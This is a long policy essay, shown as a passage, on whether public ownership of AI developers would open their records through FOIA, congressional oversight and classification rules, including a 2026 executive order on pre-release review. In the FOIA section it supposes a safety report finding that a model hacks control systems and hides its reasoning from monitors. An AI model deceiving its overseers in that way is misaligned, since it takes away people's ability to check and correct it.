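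This exclusion defeated a lawsuit by nearly 1,200 people who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. A judge awarded damages in ten test cases in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because officials had made policy choices about how to run the nuclear tests and what to tell the public. An agency could similarly argue that it had weighed a model's benefits against its dangers before releasing it. This defence would fail if staff had broken a specific safety rule, so Congress has good reason to write such rules.

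A government corporation might have less protection from lawsuits. In 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that people could sue the Tennessee Valley Authority over its commercial activities much as they could a private power company. A fisherman had sued after his boat hit a power line that workers were raising from a river, seriously injuring him and killing his passenger. If Congress set up an AI corporation under a similar statute, customers could probably sue it over a harmful chatbot, but its work for the military might be protected.

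The state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in 1953, after three civilians died in the crash of a military aircraft carrying secret equipment. Their widows asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused. The judges accepted the refusal without reading the report. Decades later the government declassified the report, which described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment.

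The government can also claim this privilege in a lawsuit against a private contractor, and judges have dismissed some cases as a result. People who sue a private developer may therefore be unable to obtain evidence about its military work. But if the government owned the developer, it would have more opportunities to claim the privilege and would often be protecting itself.

### Whistleblowers and leaks

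SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the protection. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous model may not break any law. New York removed protections for AI workers from its RAISE Act.

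Federal employees have better legal protection in some ways. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects them when they report gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety, whatever their job. Similar laws protect the staff of federal contractors. But the act does not cover employees of the intelligence agencies, who have weaker protection, or anyone who gives classified information to a journalist.

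Private developers can also restrict what their staff say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and its documents let it cancel their shares if they refused. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from doing this. It does give government employees some protection when they speak as citizens about matters of public concern, though not when they speak as part of their job.

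Classification would make the biggest difference. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He could probably have said the same after leaving a government laboratory, but he could not legally have described a classified test that had alarmed him. Axios's sources risked their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit by talking about their companies' internal models, and they would also have risked prison if those models had been classified.

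## Would state ownership open a developer's records to the public?

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release, and its staff write a report finding that the model can break into some factory control systems and sometimes hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. A journalist requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). She does not have to give a reason or be American. But her request can succeed only if she sends it to a federal agency and the report is an "agency record". Even then, the agency can refuse if one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies.

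The agency has 20 working days to decide. If it refuses, she can appeal within the agency and then sue. The agency must justify its refusal to the judge, who decides the matter afresh and can read the report in private. If only some passages are exempt, the agency must release the rest.

### Is the developer an agency?

Congress defined "agency" in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* to include any "Government corporation" or "Government controlled corporation". A developer that the government owned outright would almost certainly count as an agency unless Congress exempted it. This is less certain for a developer that the government owned only in part.

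In 1984 the government owned 85% of the ordinary shares in Conrail, a railway that Congress had assembled from seven bankrupt ones. A group of rail unions wanted documents about its workers' deferred pay rises. In *Railway Labor Executives' Ass'n v. Consolidated Rail Corp* (1984), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Conrail was not an agency because Congress had written that it should not be one. She added that she would have reached the same result without that provision. The government audited Conrail and restricted some of its decisions, much as a large private lender would, but officials did not supervise its daily business.

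Courts also consider whether the body does government work, has a federal charter and is staffed by federal employees. The act can therefore start or stop covering a company as its structure changes. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Entities Subject to FOIA* cites a 1976 ruling that the mortgage company Freddie Mac was an agency. Federal officials made up its board at the time. Congress gave it private shareholders and a different board in 1989, and by 2011 even people seeking its records accepted that the act no longer covered it.

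A 5% stake in OpenAI would almost certainly leave the company outside the act, since officials would neither run it day to day nor own much of it. The 50% stake that Bernie Sanders proposes is harder to judge. Directors appointed by a federal commission might control a developer's strategy without supervising its daily work, and the Conrail ruling suggests that such control would not be enough to bring the developer under the act.

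Congress can remove doubt about whether FOIA covers a company by naming the company in a statute. When Congress created Amtrak, the passenger railway, in 1970, it declared that the company would not be a government agency, but two years later it applied FOIA to Amtrak. A Senate committee had argued that taxpayers were entitled to know what the railway did with their money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FOIA*. In 1997 Congress limited FOIA's coverage of Amtrak to years in which the railway receives a subsidy. As of 2011, it had received one every year.

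Congress made the Postal Service subject to FOIA but removed much of that access by letting it withhold commercial information that a well-run business would not disclose. If Congress wrote the same clause for a state-owned AI developer, the developer could argue for withholding a report on an unreleased model because rivals would learn its plans.

### Is the report an agency record?

If the developer is not an agency, the journalist needs to find an agency that has the report, not just one with the right to see it. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a diabetes drug study that the government had funded with about $15 million. The study linked two of the drugs to deaths from heart disease, and critics wanted to check the raw data, some 55 million records. The agency that funded the study had the right to inspect the records and take permanent custody of them,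 but had never done either. The justices ruled 7–2 that the Freedom of Information Act covers only records an agency has actually obtained.

Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the public should have access to the records if the agency had relied on them closely enough, because secrecy does as much damage inside a private organisation serving the government as inside an agency. His approach would suit AI well, since a regulator might base an important decision on test records that only the company holds. But it would be less predictable and could expose a great deal of private research. Congress later let the public request some data from federally funded research, but the change was aimed at grants and did not cover ordinary contracts.

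Nine years later, in *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a two-part test. The agency must have created or obtained the document, and must control it when the request arrives. Control means that the agency came to possess the document through its official work, whoever wrote it. The Justice Department therefore had to hand over its copies of judges' tax rulings, although the act does not cover the courts.

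If the developer emails its safety report to the Commerce Department, which tests models, that copy is probably an agency record. If Commerce officials read the report on a screen at the company's office and leave without a copy, the report is probably not an agency record. This gives both sides a reason to keep sensitive documents at the company.

### Government control without open records

Even legal ownership of a document may not be enough to open it to the public. When the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, it acquired all their rights and powers, including title to their records. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, asked the agency for records of the two companies' political donations. The agency had access to them but swore that nobody there had ever read them.

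In *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered four factors. Two favoured Judicial Watch, because the companies had given up control of their records and the agency could do what it liked with them. But the agency's staff had not used the records or put them in its files. The judges treated use as decisive because a document that officials never consulted reveals nothing about how they made decisions.

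This reasoning makes sense if FOIA exists to show what officials do, but it works badly if the public wants to know what a government-controlled company is doing. If the government took over a failing AI developer in the same way and left the safety report unread in the company's files, the journalist would get nothing. She would have a better chance of getting any records that officials had used to run the company. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that the lower court's ruling left this possibility open.

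Representative Jason Chaffetz introduced a bill in 2011 to put both mortgage companies under the act while the government controlled them. Edward DeMarco, who then ran the housing agency, objected that it would be expensive and raise new legal questions. The cost argument was not very strong, since his agency had handled 109 requests the previous year for about $200,000. His better objection was that the boards of other troubled companies might resist a government rescue if it opened their records. A failing AI developer might do the same, especially if it still hoped to return to private ownership. The House passed a similar bill in 2017, but it did not become law.

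### Contractors and national laboratories

A government contract does not make a company an agency. The act does cover documents that a contractor stores for an agency as a records-management service, but courts read this provision narrowly. In one case summarised in the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions*, the provision did not cover the Small Business Administration's phone records, because the agency had hired Verizon to provide phone service, not to keep its records.

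An agency can control a document it has never physically held. In a 1996 case, the court treated research data as agency records. The National Cancer Institute had commissioned the research, planned to take possession of the data, barred the researchers from releasing it themselves and relied on it in its own work. If the Pentagon ordered a safety test of a military model on similar terms, the journalist could argue that the act covered the report even while the developer held the only copy.

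Government ownership of an organisation's buildings makes little difference to whether the public can see its records. The Energy Department owns almost all of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, pays for its work and approves its major projects, but a private company, UT-Battelle, runs it. When the science journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich asked for the laboratory's report on alleged research misconduct, the department refused.

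*Reich v. U.S. Department of Energy*, a March 2011 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, describes how the contractor UT-Battelle kept the final report. One of its managers brought a single copy to two meetings with officials and took it away afterwards. He had earlier emailed a draft, which one official skimmed. The judge ruled that the laboratory was not an agency and that neither version was an agency record. The department's own appeals office had concluded otherwise, and the litigation continued after this ruling. The case is therefore better evidence of how a contractor can try to avoid disclosure than of settled law.

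The contract with UT-Battelle also classed records of misconduct investigations as the contractor's property. Ownership matters because the Energy Department's rules, which are more generous than the act, let the public request any laboratory records that a contract makes government property, even while the contractor holds them. A safety test on an AI model would be part of the laboratory's main work, so the government would usually own the report. But a contractor that wanted to keep the report private would have a strong reason to negotiate an exception.

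The department's own files are easier to obtain. Its inspector general found that Sandia, another contractor-run laboratory, had improperly spent public money on lobbying to extend its contract. A journalism organisation then requested the records of the investigation, and the department released some in full and others in part, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

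### The exemptions that matter

Even if the act covers the report, the agency may be able to withhold it under the exemption for classified information, which applies to anything that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Judges can review the classification, but they usually accept a plausible explanation from the agency. The agency could easily defend classifying a description of how a model breaks into control systems, but might have more trouble defending the classification of a finding that the model misleads its monitors, unless the model was for military use.

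Another FOIA exemption covers information that **some other law keeps secret**. A 1959 statute protects almost any information about the National Security Agency's activities. Congress has also protected nuclear information, including some that is not classified. Powell, a government lawyer, relied on the Atomic Energy Act in a brief defending this secrecy. Congress could create a similar category for AI, which would let a civilian agency withhold a dangerous test result without classifying it. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information, so an agency without such a law has an incentive to classify it.

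The exemption for **trade secrets and confidential business information** became much broader in 2019. Courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped this requirement in a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

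A private developer could easily meet that standard for an unpublished safety report. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold a document, but the developer could point to what its rivals would learn from the report. It could also sue to stop the release through a reverse-FOIA action, which a court opinion republished by the Animal Legal & Historical Center explains.

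Nationalisation would take away much of this protection. The exemption covers commercial information "obtained from a person", and federal agencies do not count as persons. A government corporation could use it to protect confidential details that Nvidia supplied about its chips, but not a report by its own staff. Courts recognise only a narrow privilege for the government's own commercial information. The loss of protection is the best legal reason to expect state ownership to open more records, though a clause like the Postal Service's would cancel most of the gain.

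The government corporation would probably turn instead to the exemption for **internal deliberation**, which protects advice and drafts produced before a decision so that officials can speak frankly. It generally does not protect the underlying facts. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied the exemption to draft findings by government biologists that a proposed rule on power-station cooling systems would endanger protected species. The agencies had changed the rule before the findings were final. The corporation could likewise revise a model after an alarming draft report and release only the later, more reassuring report. It might still have to release the test scores, but it could probably withhold its staff's opinion that the first version was unsafe.

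### Extra protection for military prototypes

Companies that seek an other transaction agreement with the Pentagon, such as the one OpenAI signed in 2025, get additional protection. For five years after the Pentagon receives their proposals, business plans and confidential technical information, nobody can use FOIA to force their release. The Pentagon does not have to show that the information is a trade secret or that disclosure would do harm.

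This protection covers what a company submits when competing for an award. If the developer attached its safety report to a proposal, the journalist would have to wait five years, by which time the model would be long out of date. If it delivered the report later, as part of the work, the ordinary exemptions would apply.

### Who could get the safety report?

The table assumes that the developer has not published the report and that Congress has passed no special law about its records.

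| The developer is ... | Can the journalist request the report? | Main obstacles | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private seller | Only if an agency has obtained a copy | Trade secrets, if a copy exists | Nothing |
| A defence contractor | If the Pentagon has a copy, or ordered and used the report | Classification, trade secrets, and five-year protection for proposals | Nothing, or a heavily redacted copy |
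| 5% state-owned | Only if an agency has obtained a copy | Trade secrets, if a copy exists | Nothing |
| A government corporation | Yes | Internal deliberation, and classification of dangerous details | The main test results, with redactions |
| A contractor-run national laboratory | Usually, if the contract makes the report government property | Classification, and clauses that leave records with the contractor | A redacted copy for civilian work; little or nothing for weapons work |
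| Part of an intelligence agency | Yes | Secrecy laws and classification | Nothing, and perhaps no confirmation that the report exists |

Even where the table shows no access to the developer's records, the journalist could learn something from the government's own records. An agency's contract with a developer, its emails about the model and its own test results are all agency records. The Treasury would also have records about a 5% stake. Agencies would redact many of these documents, but the remaining text might show that a safety report existed and that officials had read it.

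She might also have to wait a long time. In August 2024 Kevin Bogardus asked the Energy Department for a report by its inspector general. Twenty-one months later, in May 2026, the department refused to release any of it, citing a secrecy law and a risk to people's safety. His appeal partly succeeded within weeks, according to the Department of Energy's *Decision and Order* (2026). A safety report that arrived after 21 months could still show whether managers had ignored a warning, but it would come too late to affect the model's release.

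### Britain's all-or-nothing rule

British law has a simpler test for companies. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers a company if the public sector owns all of it. A company with even one private shareholder falls outside the act unless ministers add it by order. The act never applied to the Royal Bank of Scotland, although the government owned as much as 84% of it after the 2008 financial crisis. The act stopped covering Royal Mail when the government sold shares in it in 2013.

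The act does not cover most contractors, although it covers information they hold on a public body's behalf. Ministers can extend it to companies that do public work but have rarely done so. The journalist could request the safety report directly from a wholly state-owned British developer, just as she could now request records from the Atomic Weapons Establishment. If a private firm held the contract, she would have to ask the ministry.

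Her chances might be better than in the United States once the act applied. A British public body that wants to withhold commercial information usually has to show that secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. Evidence that a model deceives its monitors would be a strong argument for release. But this requirement doesn't apply to information from or about the intelligence agencies, so their involvement in the test could keep much of the report secret.

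The Post Office is a discouraging example of what the law can achieve. It is wholly state-owned, and the act has covered it since 2005. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted hundreds of people who ran local branches, using evidence from faulty accounting software. The scandal came to light mainly through journalists' reporting and a lawsuit by 555 of the victims. A freedom-of-information request uncovered an offensive document about how investigators had classified suspects by race, but only in 2023, eight years after the prosecutions ended.

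### Openness or classification?

Schneier and Sanders argue that democratic oversight could make the most important AI models "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. Their proposal to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies would at least make the companies subject to FOIA. But they also want the research side to resemble a national laboratory. Private operators run most of those laboratories, and the public would have a clearer right to the records if federal employees did the work.

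Publishing the models themselves would need a separate decision. A federal court ruled in 1998 that video-conferencing software developed at Sandia was not an agency record, partly because it revealed nothing about how the Energy Department worked. A judge might treat model weights the same way. Congress or the new agency would then have to choose to release them, and would probably refuse if the model could help foreign hackers.

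Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, arguing that government control leads to less transparency and accountability. The history of the nuclear laboratories partly supports him. But he was objecting to a 5% stake, which would leave OpenAI's existing disclosure duties in place and give officials no new power to classify its work. An essay in Savage Minds argues instead that commercial control of AI shields military and intelligence matters from public oversight. Commercial control does shield the companies' own files, but an intelligence agency would keep them at least as secret.

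The strongest argument that state ownership leads to secrecy comes from classification rules. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. They generally cannot classify a private developer's own research, with nuclear secrets as the main exception. Anthropic can therefore publish a worrying test result even if officials would rather it didn't. If the government owned the company, officials could classify the same result. They already have this power over work that a contractor does for the Pentagon, but not over its other work.

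The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely tell when officials have broken this rule, because they cannot read the classified documents. The risk of undetected abuse is greatest at a state-owned site for models too dangerous to sell, where almost every useful safety report would contain something that officials could reasonably classify. A government corporation that sold ordinary AI services would have less to classify, and customers and outside researchers could test its products themselves.

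## Would Congress see more under ownership or under contracting?

The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no right to withhold records from Congress, so a committee can ask for the safety report that the journalist could not get. But the executive branch applies this rule only to committees and their chairs. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that a member acting without a committee's authority cannot demand information for oversight. Most members of the minority party lack that authority.

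### What Congress can demand

| Power | Private company | Defence contractor | State-owned developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Yes; the Senate can ask a court to enforce it | Yes, but the government may object if its secrets are involved | Yes, but the president may claim privilege |
| Budget | None | Money for the contract, with conditions | All of an agency's money; much less of a self-funding corporation's |
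| Confirmation of leaders | None | None | Agency heads, and a corporation's board if its statute requires it |
| Inspector general | None | The buying agency's, for work on the contract | Its own or its parent department's |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Almost none | Records directly related to the contract, with exceptions | Most records, except for some intelligence work |
| Government Corporation Control Act | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yearly audits and reports, if Congress lists the corporation |

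Congress can often enforce a subpoena more easily against a private company than against the government. A company cannot withhold a document from Congress just because it contains trade secrets, and a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a court to order compliance. The Senate used that law in 2016 against the head of Backpage, an advertising website that senators suspected of helping sex traffickers. Within five months, a judge ordered him to comply, and the investigating committee published its findings in January 2017.

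That law does not cover federal officials acting in their official capacity. The House has sued officials anyway, but the cases have been slow. In 2012 it sued for Attorney General Eric Holder's records on an operation in which federal agents let guns reach Mexican drug cartels. The two sides settled in 2019, four years after Holder left office. Congress can also vote to hold an official in criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold documents because the president has claimed privilege. The head of a nationalised developer might therefore find it easier to resist a subpoena than Sam Altman would today.

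The other powers would show Congress more under ownership. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, can examine almost anything at an ordinary agency and can sue for records. At a contractor, it can normally see only what relates directly to the contract. It would learn what the Pentagon paid OpenAI and got in return, but not how OpenAI tests the models it sells to everyone else. A 5% public stake would add little, since auditors could check how the Treasury managed its shares but would have no general right to inspect the company.

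Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, report to Congress twice a year and must alert it quickly to serious problems. They can demand documents from contractors. However, they are easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

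Ownership could also help the minority party get information. Under a 1928 law, any seven members of the main House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, can request information from an executive agency, which includes a government corporation. No similar law covers private companies. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue if an agency refused. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2023 without deciding the question, so agencies may feel free to ignore such requests.

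Congress has less influence over a government corporation that earns its own money. The Tennessee Valley Authority funds itself from electricity sales and does not need a yearly appropriation. The Senate confirms its directors, but the president can dismiss them, and in 2025 Trump removed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum for most of the year. A state-owned AI developer with large commercial sales could be similarly independent of Congress but still open to pressure from the president.

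The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 partly makes up for this. Corporations under the act must have an independent audit every year, which the GAO can review or carry out itself, and must send Congress an annual report. Wholly owned corporations must also submit a budget. But the act applies only to corporations Congress has listed in it, and the Postal Service, for example, is not on the list. A law nationalising a developer would have to add the company to the list for the act to apply.

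### Privilege and classification

Executive privilege is the president's power to withhold some communications to protect frank advice. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1974, while ordering Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes. It would be a weak reason to withhold a routine safety test from a committee, because no adviser wrote the test for the president. It would be a stronger reason to withhold memos about whether to release the model. Even a weak claim can delay disclosure for years, as happened in Holder's case.

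A private company cannot claim executive privilege for its own documents, but the government can try to stop it from handing over documents that contain state secrets. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but President Gerald Ford asked it not to, and the Justice Department sued to prevent it. The appeals court declined to rule for either side and told Congress and the executive branch to negotiate, and they eventually reached a compromise. The subcommittee had some bargaining power because a private company had copies and was willing to provide them.

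Classification does not legally prevent Congress from seeing a document. Members do not need security clearances, though their staff do. In practice, officials decide who needs to know, and may show a report on a test to only a few members, in a secure room, without letting them keep notes. Those members then cannot ask outside experts whether the test was any good. That would be a serious handicap in AI, where few members could judge the results themselves.

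Records may also disappear before a committee asks for them. A 1978 law makes presidential records public property, but in April 2026 the Justice Department declared the law unconstitutional and said Trump need not follow it. Judge John Bates ordered most of the White House to follow the law for now, according to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks Trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. If the White House ran a national AI project directly, a future Congress might depend on that law to find out what had happened.

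### Gaps in the audit of contracts

Contracting also limits what Congress can see, and other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules, limit it further. A prototype agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let the GAO examine the company's records, unless the company made no other agreement in the previous year that allowed a government audit. This exception is meant to attract newcomers to defence work, so it might cover an AI developer. The Pentagon can also waive the requirement if it tells Congress.

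The Pentagon did not have to notify the defence committees before signing its 2025 prototype agreement with OpenAI, because the agreement's ceiling was $200 million and advance notice was required only above $500 million. The GAO reported that year that the department needed better contracting data to judge whether such agreements worked, so Congress may struggle to evaluate them even as a group.

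Congress can repair some of this through the yearly defence authorisation act. For 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The same act requires the department to report any waiver of its safeguards for autonomous weapons, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting and fixing AI failures in the next act. These rules cover the military's use of a model, whoever owns the developer, so Congress would not learn through them about a dangerous model that the Pentagon had not bought.

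### Special access programmes

A special access programme protects information that officials consider too sensitive for ordinary classification. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot see the information without being admitted to the programme. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a new programme and report to them on its programmes every year.

For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive the normal reporting and then has to inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee, perhaps a dozen of the 535 members of Congress. They cannot discuss what they hear with most of their colleagues, so they would struggle to win a vote to stop something that worried them.

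Contractors work on special access programmes too. One such programme was the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics began building in the 1980s. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress in April 1990 that the project was on course. Weeks later, the companies admitted they would be late and could not absorb the extra cost. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. A Navy inquiry blamed managers who had passed on optimistic estimates. Secrecy probably made it harder for outsiders to catch the mistake.

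State ownership would let officials put much more AI research into such programmes, including experiments that no military customer had requested. Most of Congress might never learn about them.

### Executive Order 14409

The current test of congressional oversight is an executive order that involves neither ownership nor a purchase. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It ordered several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

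The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The 30 days run until those partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing.

The executive order did not set up any reporting to Congress. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order for giving members no unclassified summaries and the GAO no role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it was supposed to lead.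 The appropriations committees could therefore demand details before funding the clearinghouse.

The government soon began publishing less about AI. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked that the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He noted in his letter that the centre's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

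Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not release it publicly. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said on 3 August that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

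Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to work largely from memory. The final text reportedly covers only closed models and does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities. One source described the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August with nine questions about the framework and the restriction of Fable 5 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked which laws the government was relying on, who made the decisions and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials recorded the changes they told developers to make, as federal records law requires. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The letter had no legal force, and there appears to have been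 no public reply.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street and Americans for Prosperity. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but argued that Congress needed full access while writing its own AI rules. They also warned that sharing the framework only with large companies could disadvantage smaller developers.

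On 1 September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments for the document under the Freedom of Information Act. A brief from Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the matter was urgent because the clearinghouse depended on legal protections due to expire on 30 September. Congress was debating whether to renew those protections without knowing how the new system worked.

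On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page framework. Another 28, mostly emails, told developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

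The administration mainly argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It adds that the partner lists came from developers' confidential customer lists, and that other records contain legal advice or presidential deliberations. Some of this is reasonable. Publishing the benchmark could show an enemy which attacks the government cannot detect, and a list of companies with early access might help hackers choose targets.

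These reasons are less convincing for keeping the whole framework private. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August an official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or some of it may have been classified all along. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has long published the technical thresholds at which export rules apply while keeping its methods of assessment secret. The same approach would let Congress and smaller developers see which models need a review.

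### Is it a licence?

On 13 October, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He had set out the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His evidence is that the government restricted Fable 5 ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, and that OpenAI then waited for approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. He thinks developers can no longer treat a government request to hold back a model as optional. He also worries about who gets early access, since a president could secretly give his own party a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

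Critics on the right had reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI announced its limited release, said the voluntary scheme was really involuntary.

The voluntary arrangement resembles licensing in the pressure it puts on developers. But a licensing law would set criteria and usually let a company appeal against a refusal. Under the voluntary arrangement, the company agrees to wait, so there may be no formal decision for a court to review. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme without a basis in law. The voluntary form therefore helps the administration avoid the courts as well as Congress.

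Since then, the administration has announced more voluntary commitments without publishing the framework. Six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September promising internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the announced milestones involves a report to Congress.

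Private ownership leaves Congress one advantage. The 28 withheld records went to AI developers, so a committee could subpoena their copies. The government might sue to stop the developers from complying, as it did with AT&T, but it would at least have to defend the secrecy in court. If the state owned the developers, every copy would be inside the executive branch.

The GAO would be a less promising route. In 2002 it sued Vice President Cheney to find out whom his energy task force had met. That dispute was much like the present one over private meetings with an industry. Judge Bates dismissed the case, partly because neither house of Congress nor any committee had formally backed it. The GAO also cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, which might include some of the NSA's work on AI.

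### Watching the 2008 rescues

When Congress authorised the financial rescues of October 2008, it added to its ordinary oversight powers. It created a special inspector general, who could subpoena documents and investigate crimes, and a five-member Congressional Oversight Panel, appointed by congressional leaders. It also required the GAO to report at least every 60 days.

The panel, chaired by Elizabeth Warren before she became a senator, had no subpoena power, but in February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for bank shares and other assets then worth about $176 billion. Much of this gap was a subsidy that the Treasury had not clearly explained. The Treasury could reply that it was trying to prevent a collapse, not to buy shares cheaply, but Congress could now see roughly how much extra the Treasury had paid.

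The special inspector general examined why AIG's trading partners had been so well protected, and reported in November 2009 that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked eight of them to accept less than they were owed. Seven refused, and the New York Fed paid all eight in full. Emails that a congressman released in January 2010 showed the New York Fed's lawyers pressing AIG to leave details of the payments out of its reports to investors. The government owned most of AIG by then, so public ownership had not made officials want the company to be open.

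The inspector general later investigated General Motors' decision to top up the pensions of some former workers but not others, and found that Treasury officials had influenced it. Some of those officials refused to be interviewed until a House subcommittee called them to a hearing. The office also helped to convict hundreds of people for fraud and other crimes connected with the rescues, and said it had recovered more than $11 billion.

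These bodies reported mostly after the money had been paid out, and they could not reverse the AIG payments. They were effective because the law gave them staff, access and a duty to publish, so Congress did not have to keep requesting information. Executive Order 14409 created no such body. Money is also easier to audit than a model's safety. A similar body for AI would need staff who could run their own tests, and it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

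### Formal powers and the will to use them

Congress would have stronger formal powers over a state-owned developer, provided it was an ordinary agency or a corporation covered by the 1945 act. Auditors could examine all of its work, and it would send Congress budgets and reports every year. Congress sees much less of a contractor's business, and the agreements the Pentagon prefers for new technology can reduce its view further. But the advantages of ownership would largely disappear if the developer became part of an intelligence agency or moved its best models into special access programmes. In that case Congress might learn more from a private company, because it could subpoena people who do not work for the president.

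The majority party mostly decides whether Congress uses its powers. Committees could have subpoenaed the seven-page framework at any time since August, but none is publicly known to have done so. Members of the president's party have little reason to embarrass him, and the senators who wrote in August were all in the minority. Oversight that doesn't need the majority's support is therefore especially valuable, above all the audits and reports that the law requires every year.

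Even so, a few interested members can have some influence. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to brief Senate staff on plans for a Pentagon steering committee on AI. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that sustained attention from one or a few members could be enough to keep such a body a high priority for the department. But Banks was asking a department run by his own party about competition with China, which is much easier than asking it to explain a secret that might embarrass the president.

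## Can public control be designed so that it increases openness?

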